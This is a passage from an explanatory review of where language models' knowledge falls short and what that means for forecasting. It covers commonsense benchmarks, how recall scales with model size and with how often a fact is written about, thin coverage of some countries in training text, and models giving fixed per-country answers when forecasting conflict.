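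On HellaSwag, Gopher beat random guessing by 54 points, but only 22 of those came from reading the story. Some of the rest may have come from grammatical clues in the answers. In one HellaSwag question that Michaelov and colleagues reproduce, a woman is trying to wash a dog, and one of the wrong endings contains a grammatical error. A model could reject that ending without knowing anything about dogs or baths.

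Larger models were also better at guessing from the answer options alone. Between the smallest model and Gopher, the full HellaSwag score rose from 28% to 79%, but the options-only score also rose, from 26% to 57%. On PIQA, the benefit of seeing the question stopped growing at 7 billion parameters. Looking only at the full scores would make all the improvement seem to come from better common sense. Li and colleagues also found that changes unrelated to common sense, such as the wording of the prompt, could change a score by up to 19 points.

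The options-only control may remove some real common sense along with the clues. An option in PIQA describes a way of doing something, and people who don't know its purpose can often still see that it would never work. The options-only score of 73% therefore partly measures knowledge, and the 7 points that the question adds understate what Gopher knew.

The study's projection for larger models has held up less well. Li and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 100 trillion parameters to match people on three of the four benchmarks. They assumed that only the size of the model would change, and developers have since changed much else. Newer models score far higher than Gopher did, but a high score on these benchmarks still has to be compared with the model's score when it sees only the answer options, to show how much of it reflects common sense.

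### Making the context matter

The design of EWoK, the test by Ivanova and colleagues, prevents this kind of guessing. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target is correct in only one of the contexts. For example, a piano is in front of Ali in both contexts. In the first, Ali turns left, so the piano is now on Ali's right. In the second, Ali turns right, so the piano is on the left. The model gets half a point for each target that it gives a higher probability in the correct context than in the other. A model whose probabilities don't depend on the context scores 0.5.

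This design also improves on swapped sentences like the ones Kauf and colleagues used. A model might assign a higher probability to "The fox chased the rabbit" than to the reverse because the phrase is more common in its training text, whereas the sentence about Ali's piano is equally common whichever way Ali turns. The design is also closer to forecasting, because a forecaster has to revise expectations when the news reports a change in circumstances.

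The published dataset has 4,374 items in 11 areas, including social relations, the properties of materials, and quantities. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 models with between 1.3 and 70 billion parameters. The best, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 0.80, and people scored 0.95. The models did best on social interactions, where they averaged 0.86 and people scored 1.00, and worst on spatial relations, where they averaged 0.62 and people scored 0.96. For some models, replacing the names and objects in the items changed the overall score by as much as 0.07, even though these replacements should not affect the answers.

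The newest of those models, Meta's Llama 3, dates from 2024, so the 15-point gap can't be used to judge the systems that forecast now. The differences between areas may last longer. A single score for "common sense" hides them, and forecasting questions draw on some areas far more than others. For example, few questions about elections or takeovers depend on which way a person is facing.

### People disagree about common sense

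Every test so far has an answer key, and a key for common sense relies on people sharing the same expectations. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) checked whether they do, using 4,407 short statements from news reports, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and other sources. Each of 2,046 people in the United States judged 50 statements, so each statement received 23 judgments on average. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. Of the 21 people who saw "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it.

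With no answer key, the study scores participants on how often they side with the majority and how often they correctly predict what the majority thinks. The final score is the square root of the product of those two rates. Of the 35 models given the same questions, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the participants. Within a family of models, scores rose by about 8.6 points with each tenfold increase in size. But small open models such as Mistral-7B matched or beat larger commercial ones, including GPT-5. People had a small advantage because their own answers helped form the majority, but the results held up under a scoring method that addressed this.

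A second analysis scored each statement as √(c × a), where c is consensus and a is awareness. Consensus is c = 2|d − 0.5|, where d is the share of people who agree with the statement, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone gives the same answer. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected others to agree, so c = 0.73, a = 0.95 and the score is 0.83.

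To compare people with models, the researchers treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. The best model's statement scores had a correlation of 0.43 with people's scores, compared with 0.60 between the scores of two random halves of the participants.

The correlation of 0.60 between the two halves overstates how much people disagree. Each half has only 11 or 12 judgments per statement, so the two sets of scores would differ by chance even if opinion in the whole population were stable. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for smaller samples, puts the correlation between two full-sized groups at about 0.75. The best model was therefore further behind people than the gap between 0.43 and 0.60 suggests. Individual statements give clearer evidence of disagreement, because when people split 12 to 9 on a statement, they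 have no common view that a model could lack.

Kauf and colleagues' results have the same problem on a small scale. Most of the five models failed 19 of the 391 pairs in the main set. For four of those pairs, people's average ratings also contradicted the answer key. According to the key, for example, an orderly is more likely to assist a dentist than the reverse. Counting these four as gaps in the models' knowledge would be a mistake.

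Disagreement matters less for some expectations than others. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, statements of fact scored 9.4 points higher on average than opinions, on a scale of 0 to 100. The rule that an event named after a country takes place there is a factual claim that few people would dispute, while a saying about what brings success is much closer to an opinion.

Agreeing with people also doesn't guarantee that a model is right. In one EWoK item, a bakery is north of a man named Chao, who then turns around. The bakery is still north of him, because turning around doesn't move it, but participants often accepted that it was now south. A model that matched their answers would score well by Nguyen and colleagues' method and still be wrong.

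Forecasters can check many expectations against a record of outcomes, which is a better standard than majority opinion. For example, they can count how many announced takeovers closed or how many governing parties won re-election. If a model's expectation is far from the count, it has a knowledge gap, whatever most people believe. A model that knows the right rule but applies it badly is making an error of judgment instead. Some questions have no such record, for instance because the event has happened only once or twice. If people also disagree about what to expect, a tester cannot soundly conclude that the model lacks an expectation, since it may hold a different one.

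## Model size and how often a fact is written about

Whether a model can name the host city of the Australian Grand Prix depends largely on how many weights it has and how often the fact appears in its training text. Larger models recall more facts, and models of every size recall common facts better than rare ones. A larger model is therefore the obvious way to fill a knowledge gap, but how much it helps depends on how rare the missing fact is.

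### Why training keeps common facts

Each training passage that places the race in Melbourne makes "Melbourne" slightly more probable after similar words. Passages about other subjects then change many of the same weights, which can undo part of that adjustment. A fact that appears thousands of times is reinforced repeatedly, while one that appears twice may have almost no lasting effect.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested how repetition affects the amount of knowledge a model stores. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, university, employer and other details, and trained models from scratch on only these biographies. Because they chose the details at random, they could calculate how many bits of information the biographies contained. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter (model weight), compared with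 about 1 bit for models trained on each fact 100 times.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, by one estimate more than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. Real models of that size store much less, partly because most web text contains few useful facts. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much as they did without the junk. Most of the loss disappeared after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, so junk does the most damage to rare facts. Starting every useful passage with a special token, which works like a site name such as wikipedia.org, cut the twentyfold loss to a twofold one.

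### Signal and interference

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of the list, called the model's width, is usually a few thousand at most. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a concept as a direction in that space. A model can read two concepts separately if their directions are at right angles, but a space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a model has to represent many more concepts than that.

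In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can get around this limit. They trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, the network kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Packing in more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference because reading one feature also picks up some of every other feature whose direction is not at right angles to it.

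If a model stores facts in the same way, each fact has to stand out against interference from the rest. Repetition in the training text strengthens the fact's own signal, and greater width weakens the interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) give a geometric explanation for the effect of width in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. When a model fits many directions into its width, two of them typically overlap by about one divided by the square root of the width, which is 0.032 for a width of 1,000 and 0.016 for a width of 4,000. Halving the interference therefore takes four times the width. In the model families they measured, the number of parameters grows roughly as the width to the power 2.52, so quadrupling the width takes about 33 times as many parameters.

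Liu and colleagues' theory predicts that a model's error falls in inverse proportion to its width, an exponent of 1. Four families of open models gave a fitted exponent of 0.91. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that Liu and colleagues measured overlap in the model's last step, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. These measurements don't establish what limits the rest of the network, where a model probably stores most of its facts.

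### The size and frequency law

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) express this as a formula. They model the signal of a fact as its frequency in the training text, f, raised to some power h, and the interference as 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. The ratio of signal to interference is then f^h × √N. Its logarithm is h log f + ½ log N, so the effects of frequency and model size add.

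To test the idea, they asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The broadest topic was "Energy", with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, a public index of research, and the narrowest was "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify looked up each one and compared its title, authors, year, publisher or journal, and identifier with real records. It added credit for details that matched and subtracted credit for details that contradicted the record. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. The quality score is the product of the two results and runs from 0 to 1. Smith is a co-founder of SourceVerify, so the other four authors checked the service against human reviewers. In that check, the service agreed with the reviewers on 94.4% of ratings and never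 accepted a fabricated reference.

The main formula covers 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their weights for every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c)

- P is the number of parameters, in billions.
- S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how much the training text contains about it.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
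- a = 1.48, b = 0.46 and c = −5.19 are the values that fit the data best.

For a model with 40 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum in the brackets is 2.37 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −0.98, and the sigmoid turns it into a quality of 0.27. The formula gives these values for other combinations:

| Parameters | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
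| 40 billion | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 400 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Size and frequency together explain 60% of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size accounts for 42 percentage points, and frequency adds 18. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32, while Qwen3 of the same size scored 0.05.

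Smith and colleagues also report that the explained share rises from 60% to 74–94% within a single family of models. That comparison is misleading because each family's figure comes from a different calculation, a straight line fitted to the average scores of three to six models. Averaging over 24 topics removes much of the scatter. The same calculation for all 16 models explains 79%, so knowing a model's family improves the prediction much less than the reported rise suggests.

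The study is also observational, since Smith and colleagues could not change how often a fact appeared in any model's training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did so in an older paper, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They first counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with 10 such documents to over 55% on questions with 10,000. They then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, and Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, found similar declines in accuracy from popular to obscure subjects in GPT-3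 and GPT-4.

These early studies suggested that larger models would improve only slowly on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to do well on them, and Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on their 4,000 least popular questions rose only from 15% to 19% between a model with 6 billion parameters and GPT-3. Later models did much better, though on different questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Gemini 3 Pro could recall, without thinking, about 60% of the facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages.

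### How much text is worth a larger model?

Smith and colleagues found that quality rises by 0.224 for each tenfold increase in parameters within the Llama family, and by 0.080 for each tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic across the 16 dense models. By these fitted slopes, matching the gain from ten times the parameters would take 0.224/0.080 = 2.8 tenfold increases in the number of works on a topic, or roughly 600 times as many.

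The two slopes come from different fits, so the figure of 600 is only a rough guide. The sigmoid formula estimates both effects at once. Its ratio of the size effect to the text effect is 1.48/0.46 = 3.2, so a tenfold increase in size has the same effect as about 1,650 times as much text. When Smith and colleagues gave credit only for the exact title of a real paper, the ratio rose to 4, or 10,000 times as much text. The estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, but in all of them a tenfold increase in size has a much larger effect than a tenfold increase in text.

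All three estimates probably overstate how much text a single fact needs. A new paper on malaria prevention mostly adds a reference to remember and does little to reinforce existing ones, whereas a new article about the Australian Grand Prix usually repeats that the race is in Melbourne. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their count of works mixes these two effects. Even so, developers can't collect 600 times as many articles about a provincial election as journalists wrote, so a larger model may be more practical for such a subject.

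### The floor and the ceiling

The curve is nearly flat at both ends. Models at the bottom have almost no references to recall, and instead fill in a template. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B gave. On political science, the model listed Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* eight times in nine references, changing only the year. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

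A model that scores near the minimum gains little from extra text on a topic. In the table above, increasing the number of works on a topic from 100 to 10,000 raises the score of a model with 4 billion parameters by 0.05 and the score of a model with 400 billion by 0.22. A small model asked to forecast an obscure local election may therefore produce a plausible name for the electoral authority, just as Llama produced plausible publication years, even if the local press covered the election thoroughly.

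The best models have little room left to improve on well-covered topics. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85 overall, with 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the dropout score to 0.90 would take a model with about 50 trillion parameters. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are at least 20 times the size of the largest model they tested. The dropout score may also be low partly because it is hard to list ten references on a topic with only 32 indexed works.

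More parameters therefore help a frontier model mostly with rarer facts. The references that models recalled correctly show the same pattern. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had 2,419 citations, while the median for the 405B version had 806.

### From references to host cities

Smith and colleagues tested only scholarly references, and they say nobody has checked whether the same curve holds for commonsense facts or numerical quantities. A reference is hard to recall because the model has to reproduce several details exactly and most papers are seldom mentioned. A host city is one or two words that appear in nearly every report of the event. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the capital of the United States might appear a million times in a single pass through Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages. The host city of a famous race probably appears less often than that, but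 still far more often than the details of a typical paper.

Fairly small models already get most basic facts about countries right. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is". Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got at least 85% of the capitals right, and did as well on official languages. The language results are weaker evidence, because a model can often guess the language from the country's name. GPT-2 and the versions of Pythia with up to 2.8 billion parameters, by contrast, could not name the author of any book in the test.

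Some facts about a widely discussed subject are rarely written about. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared how often models knew the name of an institution or place with how often they knew the year it was founded. Models knew the names more often than the years, by 4 percentage points for obscure subjects and 25.5 points for prominent ones. Li's explanation is that each fact needs enough mentions of its own, and thousands of pages name a famous bridge while few give its opening year. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years and to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals.

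Many of the facts that forecasts need are rarely written about. Reports of a national election name the candidates repeatedly, but few mention how many days officials have to certify the count. A model might therefore know everyone on the ballot and still misjudge whether certification will come before a question's deadline. Even a small model probably knows that the Australian Grand Prix is in Melbourne, but it is much less likely to know where a regional cycling race is held, since far fewer articles mention it.

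### Whether larger models close the gap

Li's test covers a wider range of facts than scholarly references, and it supports the same law. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to accuracy, and size explained 91% of the variance. The gain depended heavily on the tier:

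| Tier (1 = best known, 7 = most obscure) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained per tenfold increase in size | 7.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 2.2 |

Most models already answer correctly about facts in the first tier, and almost none do for the last, so extra size helps most in the tiers between. The same floor and ceiling effects appeared earlier with different questions.

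Part of this pattern comes from how the test was built. Li assigned each question to a tier by checking which of six reference models, ordered by size, could answer it. If a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one failed, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the questions, all of which went against the size trend. However, size also explained 90% of the variance in scores on SimpleQA, which has no such filter, though only ten models had usable scores.

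Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and developers often quote both the total number of parameters and the smaller active number. In Li's data, the total predicts factual accuracy better than the active number does. Smith and colleagues also found that these models roughly follow the trend for dense models when plotted by total size.

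Newer models have not become better at storing facts in the same number of weights. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that factual accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. A new small model may therefore reason as well as an older large one but know fewer facts. A forecaster who switches to the small model to save money could lose facts such as host cities and electoral rules without seeing the reasoning get worse.

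*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* partly challenges the case for size. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%. But recall failures became more common, reaching 40% of facts without thinking and 33% with it. The strongest models already encode nearly all the facts in that test, and the paper predicts that future gains will come less from size than from better use of what models have stored.

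Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read. Among the facts it had encoded, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. These results are compatible with the signal-and-interference account. A rare fact's signal may be too weak to produce the answer to a question on its own, but strong enough when the model sees the surrounding Wikipedia text. In that case, the same interference causes failures of both encoding and recall, and extra size could improve both.

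Studies disagree most about whether thinking can make up for a model's small size. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking and found an average gain of only 2.3 points, ranging from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In Smith and colleagues' data, thinking raised the score of Qwen3 8B from 0.05 to 0.11 but lowered the scores of the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Some models in Li's test declined more questions when they thought, and a declined question scored zero, so some of the losses are probably not losses of knowledge. Thinking helped much more in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, but that paper tested facts from Wikipedia, and thinking is less likely to make up for a small model when the facts are rarer.

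Forecasters can expect a larger model to help most with moderately obscure facts, such as the headquarters of a medium-sized company or the host of a second-tier sporting event. It will add little on Melbourne, which smaller models can probably already answer questions about correctly, and even a model ten times larger may not get the certification rules of a single province right. A better-informed model also isn't certain to forecast better, since larger models do worse on some forecasting tasks.

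## Countries that are thinly covered in the training text

Reporters, scholars and encyclopedia editors write far more about some countries than others. The facts that models fail to recall therefore tend to be about the countries with less coverage. For example, a model is more likely to lack the knowledge it needs to answer a question about an election in Ghana than one about an election in Germany.

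### Asking about every country

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models released in 2023 on 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity, for nearly every country. The error is the gap between the model's figure and the true one, divided by the larger of the two, so it is always between 0 and 1. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the largest errors were all low-income, and the 15 with the smallest were all high-income.

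Some of this difference probably comes from the questions. Almost everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can answer "100%" without knowing anything about the country. The same absolute miss also produces a larger relative error when the true value is small. A guess of 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person has an error of 0.5 if the truth is 0.1, while a guess of 8.1 has an error of about 0.01 if the truth is 8. Carbon dioxide emissions were among the statistics with the widest gaps between regions.

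*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge of past events, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. A model wrote the questions from sources cited on the Wikipedia pages that list each country's notable events by year. Nine models answered 17,370 of these questions in English. For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. Missing recent news explains little of this, because the largest gap was still 40 points on events before 2023, which all nine models' training text could have covered. Accuracy on these older events rose with a country's GDP (a rank correlation of 0.73) but hardly at all with its population (0.15). Figures for single countries are rough because some have few questions. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, has only 31 in English about events before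 2023.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from school, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries, and used GPT-5.5 to sort them by the kind of knowledge they need. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about a country. Their scores fell in between, at 65–78%, on rules that vary by country, such as voting ages and court procedure, which forecasts of elections and trials depend on.

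Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, do no better than random guessing on it in either the original language or English. Among questions about facts tied to a particular place, 13.6% were dark overall, compared with 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. They warn against ranking countries by these figures, because the exams differ in subject and difficulty. Most of the 23 models are open and many are small, so GPT-5.5 may answer some of the dark questions correctly. On about half of Ghana's dark questions, the models did significantly worse than chance. Ignorance alone wouldn't produce that result, so either the models share an error or the answer key or translation is faulty.

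The four commercial models were 4 to 10 points more accurate on questions tied to a country when asked in the original language than in English. Errors in GPT-5.5's translations may account for some of the difference, but a model that gets a forecasting question in English may still miss a fact it could have produced in Polish.

Where a model comes from matters mainly when the model is small. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that, below 20 billion parameters, European models did best on questions about Europe, Asian models on Asia and North American models on North America. Most models, even one trained only on German text, also did well on questions about North America, so those questions may be easier. Coverage also varies within countries. According to *CARTE* (2026), models from three families know more about the Paris region and France as a whole than about the other French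 regions. A model that does well on French national politics may still know little about a regional council.

### Forecasting violence in 22 countries

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether uneven coverage also affects forecasts, using 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. It measured coverage as the number of English-language articles about conflict in the news index GDELT per event in ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. The ratio ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, a 224-fold difference. The paper classes seven countries with a ratio of 2 or less as under-covered, and four with a ratio above 10 (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland) as over-covered.

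This ratio is a poor guide to how much text about a country a model was trained on. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, more than any other country, but falls in the middle tier because ACLED lists 266,664 events there. Poland counts as over-covered largely because the ratio divides by armed conflict, and Poland has almost none. The number of articles alone would be a better guide.

The task was to predict whether deaths from armed conflict over a 30-day period would exceed 130% of a recent two-week baseline. Nemkova held out the latest 30 months for each country, which gave 660 test cases, and deaths passed the threshold in 132 of them. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o received only the country's name and the dates, and answered yes or no. There were three baselines:

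- Always yes.
- Persistence, which answers yes if deaths in the last 14 days were more than 1.3 times those in the 14 days before.
- A logistic regression, a statistical model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Its eleven inputs described the preceding 30 days, for example total deaths and whether violence was rising. They did not include the country's name.

The study scores forecasters by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of yes answers that were right) and recall (the share of escalations that got a yes). If C is the number of correct yes answers, Y the number of all yes answers and E the number of escalations, then

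F1 = 2C / (Y + E).

A higher F1 score is better. The formula leaves out correct "no" answers, so forecasters get no credit for them. A forecaster who always answers "yes" scores 0.333 when a fifth of the cases escalate.

| Forecaster | Under-covered (53 escalations in 210 cases) | Middle (74 in 330) | Over-covered (5 in 120) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
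| Persistence | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.231 | 0.306 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, country and dates only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 under-covered cases, so its score there is the same as that of a rule that always predicts escalation. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 over-covered cases and so missed all five escalations. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting.

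### One answer for each country

A model has a fixed belief about a country when it applies the same general view to every question about it, whatever the evidence. Models need some general view, since violence is far more likely to escalate in South Sudan than in Poland, but the view causes errors when the forecast doesn't change with the news. Deaths passed the threshold in 9 of South Sudan's 30 test months, so a forecast of 0.3 every month would be right on average but wouldn't distinguish dangerous months from quiet ones.

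The published precision and recall for each country imply that Llama gave the same answer in all 30 months for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o for 14. The countries for which Llama always answered yes included Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, whose conflicts are among the most heavily reported in the world, so thin coverage can't be the whole explanation. Llama seems to have answered yes for any country it associated with a current war. It always answered no for Lebanon, where full-scale war began in the autumn of 2024, after Llama's training text ended.

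A constant answer was also not necessarily a mistake. The prompt contained no evidence, and even a model that knew a country's history perfectly couldn't tell which months after its training cutoff would be violent. Its best forecast would be nearly the same probability for every month, which becomes the same word every time when the answer must be yes or no. A yes or no also doesn't show how bad the forecast behind it is. On the under-covered cases, always forecasting 1 would get a Brier score of 0.75, while always forecasting 0.25 would get 0.19. Nobody asked the models for probabilities, so it isn't clear which of these forecasts Llama's yes was closer to.

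Llama's general view of each country contained some information. Of its 456 yes answers, 110 (24%) were right, compared with the 20% expected from choosing cases at random. One reason is that it never predicted escalation in Belarus, Poland or Mexico, where none occurred.

### What the event counts changed

In the second run, Nemkova tested whether the models put a fixed belief ahead of evidence by adding the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months to the prompt. The overall scores fell to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. Nemkova concludes that the models can't interpret the data and that adding more of it to the prompt won't help.

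Accuracy rose even though F1 dropped. F1 gives no credit for a correct no, so a forecaster who says yes less often can score lower while getting more cases right. The counts changed many of Llama's fixed answers, cutting its yes answers from 456 to 201. Its share of right answers rose from 44% to 62%, and GPT-4o's from 59% to 64%, though answering no every time would have been right 80% of the time. With the counts, 21% of Llama's yes answers and 16% of GPT-4o's were correct, about what random choice would give, so the models had replaced fixed answers with something close to guesses.

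The counts were also weak evidence for this question. They covered events, including protests, while the outcome depended on deaths. They also stopped before the last 30 days, the period that the regression's inputs described. Those inputs included the two-week baseline, without which a forecaster can't tell how many deaths would pass the threshold. The regression therefore had the figures that mattered most directly to the answer, although Nemkova argues that it had less information than the language models because it had no country names. Nemkova acknowledges that models given data on deaths, or differently presented evidence, might do better.

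Results differ by country. In Myanmar, the least covered of all, GPT-4o's yes answers fell from 30 to five. Those five included all three escalations, and its F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.75. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, both models missed all seven escalations once they had the counts. These samples are too small to settle much, but they don't support a general rule that evidence makes forecasts worse in under-covered countries.

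The earlier *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 twelve weeks of death counts and a news summary, and asked whether violence would rise, fall or stay the same, or whether there would be peace. With this material, GPT-4's F1, averaged over the four categories, rose from 0.21 to 0.33 for Sudan and fell from 0.12 to 0.10 for Somalia. The scores for Ethiopia are identical with and without the material, which looks like a copying error, so the study is weak evidence.

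Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, used a similar task with 310 cases from five countries, but their prompt included conflict statistics for the previous 60 days, economic indicators and the predictions of two machine-learning models. GPT-4o said no to almost every case and scored 0.028. In the earlier task, where the prompt gave only the country and dates, it had said yes to every month in Myanmar and Sudan. The two tasks differ in details such as the length of the forecast period, but an answer that reverses with the prompt is hard to attribute to a settled belief about the country. It may be closer to a default triggered by the prompt's wording.

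Nemkova and Indukuri then had the models review their forecasts with an instruction such as to compare sources or give more weight to recent evidence. Llama's score rose from 0.278 to 0.379 when the instruction matched the problem the model had identified, and GPT-4o reached 0.345 with a randomly chosen instruction. Always answering yes would have scored 0.347 on these cases, so much of the gain may come from the models answering yes more often.

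### Trained regression, untrained models

Nemkova trained the regression on 968 earlier cases from the same 22 countries. The regression could learn from these cases how often deaths jump after a quiet or violent month. Its training also gave extra weight to escalations, which encourages the yes answers that F1 rewards. The language models received no examples. A fairer comparison would show them some past cases with outcomes, or train them on the same 968.

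The regression's lead over Llama without event counts, 0.402 to 0.374, is also too small to mean much. The paper gives no margins of error, but Nemkova and Indukuri report a range of 0.200 to 0.353 around a score of 0.278, on data with about half as many escalations. That suggests scores on the 660 cases could be off by roughly 0.05 in either direction. The regression's lead over both models with event counts is well outside this margin.

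The over-covered tier has too few escalations to support a conclusion by itself. There were five, four in Iran and one in Israel, so each one changes recall by 20 points. GPT-4o answered no every time, which gave it an F1 of zero but made it right in 115 of the 120 cases, while the regression was right in 103. The regression flagged Israel in October 2023, the month of the Hamas attack. This was probably luck, because its inputs covered only the preceding weeks of violence, which can hardly have given warning of a surprise attack.

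The test runs from September 2023 to February 2026, while GPT-4o's documented knowledge cutoff is October 2023 and Llama 3.3's is December 2023. The training text could have covered at most a few of the 30 months per country, and GPT-4o's forecast for Israel in October 2023 was still no. Outdated training text affects far more cases than leaked outcomes do. For most test months, the text contained nothing about the state of the war at the time, so a poor forecast may reflect old news as much as thin coverage.

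Both models date from 2024, and neither was trained to think before answering. Nemkova cautions that reasoning models may behave differently. The study is therefore better evidence that models can fail this way than of how often models in use in late 2026 do.

### Changing only the country's name

Changing only the country's name in a prompt is the cleanest way to detect a fixed belief about a country. *Signal or Spurious Cue?* (2026) did this with forecasts of how individual people had answered survey questions. It attached a randomly chosen country to an anonymous record and told the model that the choice was random, but the forecasts still moved toward the named country's population. Labeling a record with the person's true country reduced the error. A belief about a country can therefore improve a forecast, but models don't reliably ignore it when told that the country was chosen at random.

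Changing a country's name had little effect in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), which had models estimate how willing people in each country think others are to act on climate change. Swapping the names while keeping the data changed the average error by less than one percentage point, even though models given only the names had made reasonably accurate estimates. The data included people's own willingness to act, which is closely related to the answer, while the event counts in the conflict study had little to do with deaths. Models may rely on a country's name mainly when the rest of the prompt doesn't help much.

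Some of a model's apparent beliefs about a country reflect a bias that affects its judgments of most countries. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) compared two models' ratings of democracy with those of experts on 54 questions. GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries less democratic than the experts did, and Llama 3.1 rated 97% of countries more democratic. Someone who checked only Llama's rating of Mali might conclude that it knew too little about Mali, when it made the same kind of error about nearly every country.

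## Wrong memories held with confidence

A model that needs a fact for a forecast may recall it correctly, fail to recall it, or state something false as though it remembered it. Confident false recall can do more harm than having no memory, because it pulls the forecast toward a wrong answer, whereas a model that never learned the fact or can't recall it is left uncertain.

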